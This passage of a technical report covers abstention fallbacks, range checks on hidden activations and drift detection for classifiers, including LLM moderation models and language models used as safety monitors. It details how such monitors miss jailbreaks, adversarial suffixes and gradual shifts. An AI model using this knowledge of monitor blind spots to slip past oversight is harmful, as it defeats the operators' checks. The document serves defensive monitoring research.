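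The calibration prompts were all harmless, however, and the prompts after the shift were all harmful. The calibration scores therefore contained no information about how often the classifiers miss harmful prompts, and part of the loss in the table may be ordinary failure to recognise harm. The mismatch also makes the collapse harder to interpret, because if harmless and harmful prompts barely overlap, ratios near zero are partly correct and even perfect estimates could not fix the threshold.

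The recovery may also have come with more abstention. A set that holds both labels always includes the true one, so a system can reach a 100% inclusion rate by abstaining on every input. Leong did not measure set sizes or the abstention rate, but after reweighting, DeBERTa's inclusion rate on jailbreaks was 98.5%, higher than the 91% before the shift, which suggests that its sets had grown.

### What happens after an abstention

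The simplest fallback is a fixed action, such as blocking or allowing the input. A moderation system that blocks whenever it abstains treats those prompts as if it had labelled them unsafe, and the operator could get the same result by moving the classifier's threshold. Sending the input to a person or a stronger model can instead add information that the classifier did not have.

The example with a million prompts shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose all 1,000 OOD prompts are harmful, all the others are harmless, the classifier would label every prompt safe, and the reviewers make no mistakes. As before, the loss is 10 for letting a harmful prompt through, 1 for blocking a harmless one and 0.1 for each review.

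| Fallback | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Block | 200 | 49,950 | 51,950 |
| Review | 200 | 0 | 7,075 |

Blocking is by far the worst option here because so few of the abstentions are on harmful prompts, even though letting a harmful prompt through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Review is best as long as each review has a loss below about 0.16. If letting a harmful prompt through had a loss of 100, blocking would be better than allowing.

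Human review isn't always possible, because some AI services promise customers that nobody will read their prompts. For such cases, Faulkner and colleagues propose accepting the decisions with high correctness scores and sending the others to a stronger automated evaluator where the privacy rules permit it. Their results suggest that such an evaluator can raise accuracy, though the gains varied by dataset and several datasets showed none. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples, judged whether Granite Guardian's decisions were correct, and was right 84% of the time. Because there are only two labels, reversing each decision it called wrong would raise Granite Guardian's accuracy from 58% to 84%. For Qwen3Guard, the best version would raise accuracy from 68% to 79%.

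The fallback can also be a less capable model, as in Anthropic's biology safeguards. A user with a harmless request still gets an answer, and one with a harmful request gets less help. This option needs no reviewer, but it is useful only if the weaker model is much less dangerous in the restricted subject.

Leong suggests that a system with two classifiers choose its response by how strongly they disagree. If the main classifier calls a prompt safe but the second gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.99, the system escalates the prompt as a suspected attack. If the second gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.99, a person reviews it. Leong describes these rules as heuristics and has not validated them.

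### Empty replies read as scores

A fallback works only if the system detects that it has no label. While testing language models as safety monitors, Leong found a case where the system did not. Each model had to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. Reasoning models first work through a problem in hidden text, which counts towards the reply's length limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty reply to all 100 prompts.

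Leong's software scored each empty reply as 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early screening test seemed to rate every prompt as maximally dangerous, and Leong at first suspected a side effect of their training. With a limit of 500 tokens, the three reasoning models separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

A default of 1.0 causes false alarms, which someone will probably notice. Defaulting to "safe" would be more dangerous, because o3 needed more tokens to assess harmful prompts. Half of its replies were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts, but harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix required a limit of 117. With a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would score nearly all the harmless prompts but only about 13% of the harmful ones. A system that treated empty replies as "safe" would let most of the harmful prompts through, and an operator who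 tested it on harmless traffic would see nothing wrong. Leong did not establish whether the harmful content, the suffix or the greater length of these prompts caused the difference.

Software should therefore treat an empty or unreadable reply as an abstention and send the prompt to the fallback.

### The fallback gets the harder cases

Selective risk measures errors only on the inputs that the classifier answers, and a good abstention rule passes the difficult ones to someone else. For example, the SIFT detector of Mohammad and colleagues judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. To keep its error rate below 25% with high confidence, it has to abstain on about half of all reasoning traces.

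When SIFT answers everything, 32.1% of its verdicts are wrong. At 45% coverage, this falls to 20.3%, so the other 55% of traces must have an error rate of about 42%, close to guessing. Mohammad and colleagues report the selective risk at several levels of coverage, so the same calculation gives the error rate in each band of confidence.

| Traces, ordered by SIFT's confidence | Error rate |
|---|---|
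| Most confident 25% | 6% |
| Next 20% | 38% |
| Next 20% | 45% |
| Next 20% | 52% |
| Least confident 15% | 24% |

The last row goes against the pattern. SIFT was right more often on its least confident traces than on most of the others, so abstaining on only those traces would have raised the error rate from 32.1% to 33.5%. An abstention rule that reduces errors at low coverage can still increase them at high coverage.

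The whole system's performance depends on how well the fallback handles the difficult cases. If reviewers get 30% of SIFT's abstained traces wrong, the overall error rate is about 26%, well above the selective risk of 20%. Testing the reviewers on a random sample of traces would probably underestimate their error rate on abstained traces, because the sample would include easy ones.

Differences in coverage also distort comparisons between systems. SIFT scored 0.72 on a combined measure of consistency and sensitivity while answering about half the traces, whereas the best single rival scored 0.67 while answering all of them. When Mohammad and colleagues compared SIFT with an ensemble of simpler detectors, with both at 70% coverage, SIFT scored 0.64 and the ensemble scored 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

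## Range checks on inputs and on hidden activations

A range check sets a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j for each of d monitored values, and rejects an input if any value falls outside its limits. Together the limits form a box. Storing the box takes 2d numbers, however large the training set, and testing an input takes at most 2d comparisons. The check needs no probabilities, distances or labelled errors. When it rejects an input, the operator can see which value broke which limit.

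### Faults that a box catches

The check works best on faults that push a value far outside its normal range. Suppose a hospital model's training data contain body temperatures from 35 to 42 °C. If a new thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, normal readings are around 98 and the check rejects them all. It also rejects readings from a sensor stuck at zero, and inputs far outside the training range on which a saturated network stays confident.

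Unit errors are harder to catch when the normal range is wide. Under the runway detector's operating conditions, the aircraft's height above the runway runs from about 6 to 369 metres. If the altimeter switched to feet, the check would reject readings above 369, or true heights above 112 metres. On a three-degree approach starting 3 nautical miles out, it would catch the error for roughly the first 63% of the descent. Below 112 metres, the reading would still be wrong by a factor of 3.3, but the check would accept it because it is within the limits.

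### How often a box rejects normal inputs

An upper bound on the false-alarm rate follows from exchangeability, the same assumption that conformal prediction uses.

1. Put the n training points and one new normal point together. If they are exchangeable, the new point is equally likely to be any of the n + 1.
2. The new point exceeds the upper limit u_j only if it has the highest value of feature j in the whole group. At most one point does, so the probability is at most 1/(n + 1).
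3. The same holds for the lower limit, so the new point breaks a limit on feature j with probability at most 2/(n + 1).
4. Adding this up over d features gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2d/(n + 1).

With 9,999 training points, the bound is 0.4% for 20 values but 82% for 4,096, a common width for a language model's hidden layers. Keeping the bound at 1% with 4,096 values would take about 819,000 training points. The true rate depends on how the values are related. With 9,999 points and 4,096 values, it is 56% if the values vary independently and only 0.02% if they all rise and fall together.

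Limits on hidden values, like thresholds on OOD scores, should come from held-out data.

Strict limits are also sensitive to bad data. If one training record contains a temperature of 98.6 by mistake, the upper limit becomes 98.6 and many Fahrenheit readings pass. An operator can guard against this by discarding the most extreme 1% of training values at each end, but the check on each value then rejects about 2% of normal inputs. With 20 values, the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 40%.

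### What fits inside the box

A box ignores how the values relate to each other. An aircraft 3 nautical miles from the runway and 10 metres above its level is dangerously low, but both numbers are within the ranges for a normal approach. The operating conditions in the runway experiment avoid this by limiting the angle of the approach path instead of the height. The angle must be between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the low aircraft's is 0.1 degrees, so the check rejects it. An engineer who knows how two values should be related can often monitor their ratio or difference instead.

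The problem grows with the number of values. If normal inputs fill a ball, the ball takes up 79% of its enclosing box in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. The rest of the box is empty corners, where several values are close to their limits at once.

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier work in chemical process engineering used boxes to limit learned models' inputs. A box suits simulated data that an engineer has sampled densely across all combinations of inputs. Measurements from real plants rarely fill a box, so the box includes inputs for which the model isn't valid.

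The convex hull of the training points is a tighter alternative to a box, but ordinary test images almost never fall inside it. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that the same is true of the network's features as of pixel values. A new point falls outside the hull exactly when it would be a corner of the hull of all n + 1 points. The false-alarm rate is therefore the expected share of points that are corners, and in high dimensions nearly all of them are. By contrast, at most 2d points can set the limits of a box in d dimensions.

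A hull can also be too loose. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) points out that it may contain large areas with no training data when the features are correlated. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore first test the training data for holes and separate clusters. If they find any, they fit a one-class support vector machine, which can follow an irregular boundary. Otherwise, they use the hull.

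### From inputs to hidden values

Raw text has few numerical properties to check. An operator can limit a prompt's length or its share of unusual characters, but token IDs are arbitrary labels, so a range of them is meaningless. The range check therefore has to be applied to the network's hidden activations.

Range checks on hidden activations can also capture some of the relationships between inputs that a box on the inputs misses. A hidden unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs before applying its activation function, so a limit on that sum restricts a combination of inputs. Suppose a unit computes the aircraft's height minus 0.0524 times its distance from the runway, both in metres. The result is between about −78 and 78 for normal approaches, but −281 for the aircraft at 10 metres. A box on many such units cuts off many of the empty corners of the input box, although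 the network may not have a unit for the combination that matters.

The strongest results for hidden range checks concern hardware faults. Radiation or electrical interference can flip a single bit of a stored weight. Most weights are close to zero, and flipping the top exponent bit of a small 32-bit number multiplies it by 2^128, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped random sign and exponent bits in three image classifiers and checked each layer's activations against limits derived from training images. In one of the classifiers, ResNet-50, the fault had turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 98% of the out-of-range cases. When every activation stayed in range, the probability of such an error was about 0.005%. This is close to an ideal use of a range check, because the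 same fault causes both the error and the extreme value.

Geissler and colleagues recorded limits for whole layers, which would be much too loose in a language model. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a few hidden values are often thousands of times larger than the rest. In gpt-oss-20b, one value reached 43,008 in a vector whose median size was 5.9. A shared limit of 43,008 would let a typical value grow about 7,000-fold before the check flagged it, so each value needs its own limits.

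Each model needs its own limits too. The largest activation was 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. The maximum also changed during training, rising from 7,648 to 10,240 in successive versions of Ling-mini. An operator who updates the underlying model has to record the limits again, just as they would have to set a new threshold for a probe on hidden states.

The model produces one hidden vector for each token in a prompt, and a strict check would reject the prompt if any token's vector broke a limit. The false-alarm bound still applies, but n is the number of prompts used to set the limits, however many tokens they contain, because tokens from the same prompt are too closely related to count as separate exchangeable points.

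### Before or after the activation

A range check on hidden activations can miss an extreme input if the unit saturates. For example, if a unit computes tanh(20(x − 0.5)) and the training inputs range from 0 to 1, then at x = 1 the input to the tanh is 10, and the output is already within about 4 billionths of its limit of 1.

| Input x | Before the tanh | After the tanh, 64-bit | After the tanh, 32-bit |
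|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (edge of training range) | 10 | 0.9999999959 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 14 | 0.9999999999986 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

A check before the tanh, with an upper limit of 10, easily rejects the last two inputs. A check after the tanh also rejects them in 64-bit arithmetic, but by only 4 billionths. In 32-bit arithmetic, all three outputs are exactly 1, so the second check accepts them. Many deployed networks use formats even less precise than 32-bit.

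Because tanh is strictly increasing, a range check before it and one after it would reject the same inputs if arithmetic were exact. ReLU turns every negative total into 0, so the two checks can disagree. If a unit's totals ranged from −2 to 5 in training, a check before the ReLU rejects a total of −1,000, but a check after it accepts the resulting 0, which is within the training range of 0 to 5.

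Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, compared monitoring before and after the ReLU in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their monitor uses an interval for each unit that covers about 95% of its normal values, and raises an alarm when too many units fall outside their intervals. They set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified images caused no alarm. In the last hidden layer, monitoring before the ReLU caught 39% of traffic-sign pictures, which belong to none of the network's classes, and 22% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images. Monitoring after the ReLU caught 3% and 2%, less than raising an alarm at random on 10% of inputs would have caught.

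Checking a layer's totals before the activation doesn't help if an earlier layer has already saturated. By the convergence theorem, the later layers of a tanh network receive almost constant values from far-away inputs, so their totals stop changing too. Those totals may be out of range if the first layer has saturated in a combination that never occurred in training, but if the combination is familiar, every later layer looks normal. To detect distance in a tanh network, the operator should therefore check the inputs or the first layer's totals.

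### One box per cluster

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, reduced the empty space by using many small boxes instead of a single large one.

1. Run the training data through the network and record the values of one or more late layers, keeping only correctly classified examples.
2. Divide each class's examples into clusters of similar values.
3. Record a box for each cluster.
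4. For a new input, look up the boxes of the class that the network predicts. Accept the label if the values fall inside any one of them, and abstain otherwise.

When the monitor checks several layers, it accepts an input only if the input passes the check at every layer. It would reject prompt B from the earlier moderation example because B lay between the safe class's two clumps, even though it was at the centre of the class. It can also reject an input whose hidden values match one class but which the classifier labels as another.

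The monitor never rejects an input it was built from. Henzinger and colleagues stress that an accepted input is not guaranteed to resemble the training data, because a box also contains points unlike any training example.

Smaller boxes cause more false alarms. If each of k groups has its own box, up to 2d points per group can set the box's limits, so the bound rises to 2dk/(n + 1). This holds if a fixed rule, such as the predicted class, assigns points to groups. In the tests by Henzinger and colleagues, the network for handwritten digits had 40 units in its last hidden layer, 10 classes and 60,000 training images, for a bound of 1.3%. The network for German traffic signs had 84 units, and the full dataset has 43 classes and 39,209 training images, for a bound of 18%. Dividing each class into clusters raises both figures.

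The researchers found that the traffic-sign data were too sparse for the boxes to stabilize, so they enlarged the boxes by 10%. For digits, with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. This method is unsuitable for saturated tanh units. If a unit's recorded range is −1 to 1, enlarging it by 10% gives −1.1 to 1.1, and a tanh output can never fall outside that range.

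Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons in place of boxes. Balls were too coarse because they allow every unit the same spread. Octagons capture some correlations by also limiting the sum and difference of each pair of values. But boxes on four layers caught more new digit classes than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

Small disturbances, such as camera noise, can push a value just over a limit even when the input is otherwise normal. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng calculates how far each unit's value could move under a small perturbation and builds the monitor from those worst cases. This reduces false alarms but enlarges the region the monitor accepts.

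### Counting the values out of range

A strict check rejects an input if any one value is out of range, so its false-alarm rate rises with d. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) instead counts the hidden units that are out of range and uses the count as an OOD score. For tabular data, it sets each unit's limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of its pre-ReLU values on the training data.

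With 2,000 units, an average of 40 per input are out of range on the data used to set the limits. If the system abstains when at least 200 are out of range, it will abstain on at most 20% of those inputs, because a larger share would push the average above 40. The actual rate is usually much lower, but it depends on how strongly the units vary together, so an operator should set the threshold from counts on held-out inputs.

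Hinkamp and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabular datasets, using small classifiers with 100, 500 or 1,000 units per hidden layer. Its mean AUROC was at least 0.79 at every size, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods, an autoencoder. Checking the test data took about 2 milliseconds, not counting the classifier's own computation, which has to run anyway. The fastest of the other methods took 3.7 milliseconds. The choice of datasets somewhat favoured the method, since the researchers selected those with at least 30 features on which their classifiers reached 70% accuracy.

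The less extreme percentile limits gave an AUROC of nearly 0.8, while limits just beyond the lowest and highest training values gave at most 0.76. Many slightly unusual units together can reveal an unfamiliar input, even though each one alone is weak evidence.

Even on untrained networks, the method had a higher mean AUROC than nearly all the rival methods, and training improved the results further. An untrained unit computes a random combination of the inputs, and limits on hundreds of these combinations exclude much of the empty space in the input box. The untrained result suggests that much of the score measures general unfamiliarity and has little to do with which inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong.

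RangeAD also did well on more complex data. An audio classifier had to detect gunshots among ordinary street noises, and the best version of RangeAD reached an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.80 for the best rival. On photographs, with pictures of space as the unfamiliar inputs, the figures were 0.96 and 0.68. But the photograph test was easy, because the familiar images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes and the network had probably seen most of them in training. Memory limits also meant that two of the three rivals had only a tenth of the preparation data.

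### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (BBAS) combines clustering with counting. It is designed for convolutional networks, in which each channel of a layer detects one pattern across the image. For each channel, BBAS monitors the share of positions where the channel is active and its lowest and highest values before the activation function. It also monitors the last hidden layer.

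BBAS divides each class into many clusters, roughly the square root of its number of training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each class gets about 22 clusters of 23 images. Rejecting every image that breaks any of a box's limits would be useless with so few images per box, because a new image from the same cluster would break the limits on each value with a probability of up to 2/24, or 8%. In the last hidden layer alone, that is up to about 43 of the 512 values. BBAS therefore counts the broken limits for each of the predicted class's boxes and uses the lowest count as its score. A variant adds up how far the values fall outside the limits. A second refinement calculates the score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's class probabilities.

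The table compares the count-based versions with other detectors by AUROC. GEN is another score based on the network's output probabilities, and SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBAS, predicted class only | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.918 | 0.755 |
| BBAS, averaged over classes | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.951 | 0.786 |
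| Nearest neighbour | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.743 | 0.554 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| GEN | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.898 | 0.769 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.965 | 0.814 |

On CIFAR-100, BBAS is clearly the best of these detectors for far-OOD images but no better than plain confidence for near-OOD ones. Averaging over classes helps most on ImageNet, where the network can confuse 1,000 classes, and the averaged version ranks second to SCALE on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

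Monitoring more layers improved detection of far-OOD inputs but worsened detection of near-OOD ones. With only the last hidden layer, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.835 for far inputs and 0.796 for near ones. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each block raised the far AUROC to 0.900 and lowered the near AUROC to 0.771. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which differ in far-OOD images but are much the same in a new class of similar photographs. For near-OOD inputs, limits on those layers therefore add noise to the count without adding information.

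BBAS did better on near-OOD inputs with transformers. On ImageNet with Swin-T, an image transformer, the averaged version reached 0.830, compared with 0.790 for the best other method. That is encouraging for moderation models, most of which are also transformers, but the tests covered only images.

BBAS also scales most of its monitored values so that each group forms a vector of length 1. This improves detection on images, but it removes information about overall size, much as saturation does. If a fault doubled every activation in a layer, the scaled values and the shares of active positions would stay the same, and so would the score. An operator concerned about such faults needs a separate limit on the vector's length before scaling.

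### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied range checks to all three reasons for abstaining on runway images.

- **Flight parameters.** A box on the aircraft's distance, two path angles, roll, pitch and yaw checks the operating conditions. Its limits come from the specification instead of the training data.
- **Image properties.** Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges check whether the image resembles the training images.
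- **Logits.** Boxes around clusters of logits from correct training detections look for signs that the detector is wrong.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives selective risk as a percentage of accepted images and the other results as percentages of all images.

| Checks in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
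|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| Flight parameters | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
| Logits | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
| Flight parameters and logits | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

Together, the three checks caught almost half the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement one another. However, the checks also rejected 41% of all images. They caught 9.7 percentage points of errors, but rejecting that many images at random would have caught 8.2, so the selective risk fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The small overlap between the checks is weak evidence that they complement one another, since random rejections would overlap about as little.

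Only the logit check did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The check on flight parameters has a different justification, since the specification requires the system to reject any image from outside the operating conditions. Such a rejection still counts as wrong here if the detector happens to be right. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in a safety-critical system as they stand.

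In a second test, the researchers corrupted the images at three levels of severity. The flight data did not change, so only the results of the other two checks could change. The table shows three of the 15 combinations, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Detector errors | Caught by image properties | Correct outputs rejected by image properties | Caught by logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
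| Noise, severe | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| Fog, severe | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |

With severe noise, the check on image properties rejected every image, which is reasonable when four in five outputs are wrong. The logit check rejected 13% of the noisy images, but the detector was wrong on only about a third of those, so the check did worse than rejecting images at random. This may be because it examines only the runways that the detector reports, and has nothing to examine when the detector finds none.

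In severe fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the check on image properties rejected nearly all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. It matters little if a pilot can land by instruments, but a system with no other position estimate would be left without a source that was usually right.

Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's error rate. But the check on image properties rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as of clean images, because the blur barely changed the four properties relative to their limits.

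## Gradual shift and monitoring over time

In the runway experiment, frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the range check on image properties rejected no more images than before. Slow changes can also raise the error rate without causing more rejections. As a camera lens gets dirty or users change how they phrase requests, inputs may shift a little each week while almost all stay within the limits. To detect this shift, a monitor has to combine evidence from many inputs.

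### A drift that stays within the limits

Suppose a monitored feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a range check accepts values from −3 to 3. The check rejects 0.27% of inputs. If the mean then moves to 0.5, the upper limit is 2.5 standard deviations above it and the lower limit is 3.5 below. The check now rejects 0.62% of inputs for being too high and 0.02% for being too low, a total of 0.64%, so it still accepts more than 99% of the drifted inputs.

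An operator could watch the rejection rate instead of single rejections, but that is slow. In 500 inputs, the expected number of rejections is 1.4 without the drift and 3.2 with it, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. Averaging the input values reveals the drift much sooner. The average of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a drift of 0.5 moves it by five standard deviations.

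A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses this information without fixing the number of inputs in advance. It keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and updates it with each input x:

S ← max(0, S + x − k).

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in S. It is usually set to half the drift the operator wants to detect, which makes k 0.25 here. Each input then lowers S by 0.25 on average before the drift, so S keeps returning to zero, and raises it by 0.25 on average afterward. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

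Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of inputs before an alarm when the inputs are independent and normally distributed:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the mean minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With h = 8:

- Without the drift, Δ is −0.25 and the average is 738 inputs.
- With the drift, Δ is 0.25 and the average is 29 inputs.

This CUSUM responds only to increases. Adding a second CUSUM for decreases halves the average time between false alarms to 369 inputs, almost the same as the range check's 370. The pair detects the drift after about 29 inputs on average, while the range check first rejects an input after about 155.

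A false alarm every few hundred prompts is too frequent for a service that receives a million prompts a day. Raising h from 8 to 20 increases the average time between false alarms from 738 to about 316,000 inputs, but increases the detection delay only from 29 to 77 inputs. Real traffic can cause more false alarms than the formula predicts, because prompts from the same session resemble each other and so are not independent.

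### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

A CUSUM on a feature's value detects a change in its mean, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test detects a change anywhere in the distribution. The sliding-window version keeps the latest scores, often 100 or 200 of them, and compares them with a reference sample. For each value v, it computes the share of scores at or below v in the window and in the reference. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3.

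The window test discards everything older than w inputs, so it is poor at detecting partial shifts. If a new kind of prompt makes up 4% of the traffic and the rest is unchanged, the true difference between the two distributions is at most 0.04. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm threshold was 0.187, so a difference of 0.04 would have been indistinguishable from random variation. A larger window reduces that variation. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detection on satellite images generally improved with window size, but a larger window also takes longer to fill with shifted images.

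The standard KS test limits false alarms for a single comparison, but a monitor makes a new comparison with every input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they fixed the sample size in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%.

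Leong therefore set the KS threshold by simulation. For each classifier, he ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This controls false alarms only for streams of similar length and content. The threshold is also imprecise, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on the two highest.

### Test martingales

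A test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. It works like a series of bets that the data have changed.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. For each new score, compute a p-value from the reference scores. A low p-value means that few reference scores are as extreme as this one.
3. Multiply the wealth by κp^(κ−1). With Leong's choice of κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.49.
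4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in a fair bet ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires the p-values to remain valid given everything observed so far.

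The martingale accumulates evidence from its entire history, which is a disadvantage if the shift comes late. Each ordinary input lowers the logarithm of the wealth by about 0.5 on average. After 100 ordinary inputs, the wealth is typically around 10⁻²², and the inputs after a later shift have to make up that loss before the alarm sounds.

Leong addressed this by running 50 martingales at once, starting a new one with each input and raising the alarm threshold to 50/α. The guarantee then covers at most 50 inputs. It also requires valid p-values, and Leong did not prove that they are valid when the monitor reuses the same reference sample. In tests without a shift, this method raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS test, but the scores in those tests came from the reference sample itself.

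It was also often less sensitive. When the share of shifted prompts rose to 20% over 50 prompts, it detected the shift in 13% of streams with Llama Guard, compared with 97% for the KS test.

### Leong's test on moderation classifiers

In the main experiment, Leong applied the KS test to the scores of four moderation classifiers under five kinds of shift. Leong ran each combination with 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores), for a total of 800 runs. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones. The table gives the average delay, in prompts, between the start of the shift and the alarm.

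| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long contexts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The easiest classifier to monitor depended on the type of shift. Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with Llama Guard as with DeBERTa, but adversarial suffixes took less time with Llama Guard. An operator who measures the delay on one classifier therefore can't assume the same delay on another.

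A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm came after the shift began and a separate stream of harmless prompts caused no alarm. Both conditions held in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them, the alarm came before any shifted prompt arrived, and in 45, the harmless stream caused an alarm. Seven runs had both problems.

As Leong acknowledges, the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. The results don't show that it detects lost accuracy. The traffic changed in a single step from the reference prompts, which were all harmless, to the shifted prompts, which were mostly harmful. A moderation model that still worked perfectly would give the new prompts much higher scores and trigger the alarm.

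The test material also had flaws. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long-context examples contained only harmless wrapper text. About 14% to 20% of the reviewed paraphrases were refusals from the model asked to write them, although removing the identified refusals made little difference in a smaller test.

Slower shifts took longer to detect. With DeBERTa and paraphrases, the KS test's delay was 94 prompts when the shift built up over 50 prompts and 210 when it built up over 200. A martingale that used the full history had shorter delays of 84 and 155 prompts, but it had 500 reference scores and the KS test had 100. In further tests with the 50-prompt build-up, the KS test was faster when both had the same 500 reference scores.

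### Small shares of shifted traffic

Leong also simulated streams of normal prompts with a small, constant share of shifted prompts mixed in. The table gives the smallest share of shifted prompts that each method detected in at least 80% of streams. EWMA, an exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent scores more weight than older ones.

| Method | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
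|---|---|---|---|
| KS test, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

CUSUM could detect a shift in a much smaller share of prompts than the KS test could. When 4% of prompts were shifted, the signal was weak, so CUSUM needed about 931 prompts to detect it, of which about 37 were shifted. At 12%, CUSUM was much faster, and the KS test detected only 55% of the shifts.

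The simulation probably makes all these methods look better than they would in use. It drew scores from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores on paraphrases, used 20 shifted streams for each share, and started every detector exactly when the shift began.

Harmless traffic can also vary enough to cause false alarms. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. On this mixture, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

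CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed traffic approached 100% in one run but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of the same experiment. Leong did not resolve the difference, so CUSUM's advantage on small shares remains unproven for real traffic.

### Limits that follow the drift

An operator who gets frequent false alarms may start refitting the limits to recent data, which can hide a drift. Suppose the mean of a feature rises by half a standard deviation at the start of each month, and the operator always sets the limits at ±3 standard deviations around the previous month's mean. The check never rejects more than 0.64% of inputs. After a year, the mean has moved by six standard deviations. The original limits would reject 99.9% of inputs, but the refitted limits still accept almost all of them, even though the classifier has not been retrained.

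Adding new data without removing the old causes a different problem, which is that the limits of a strict range check can widen but never narrow.

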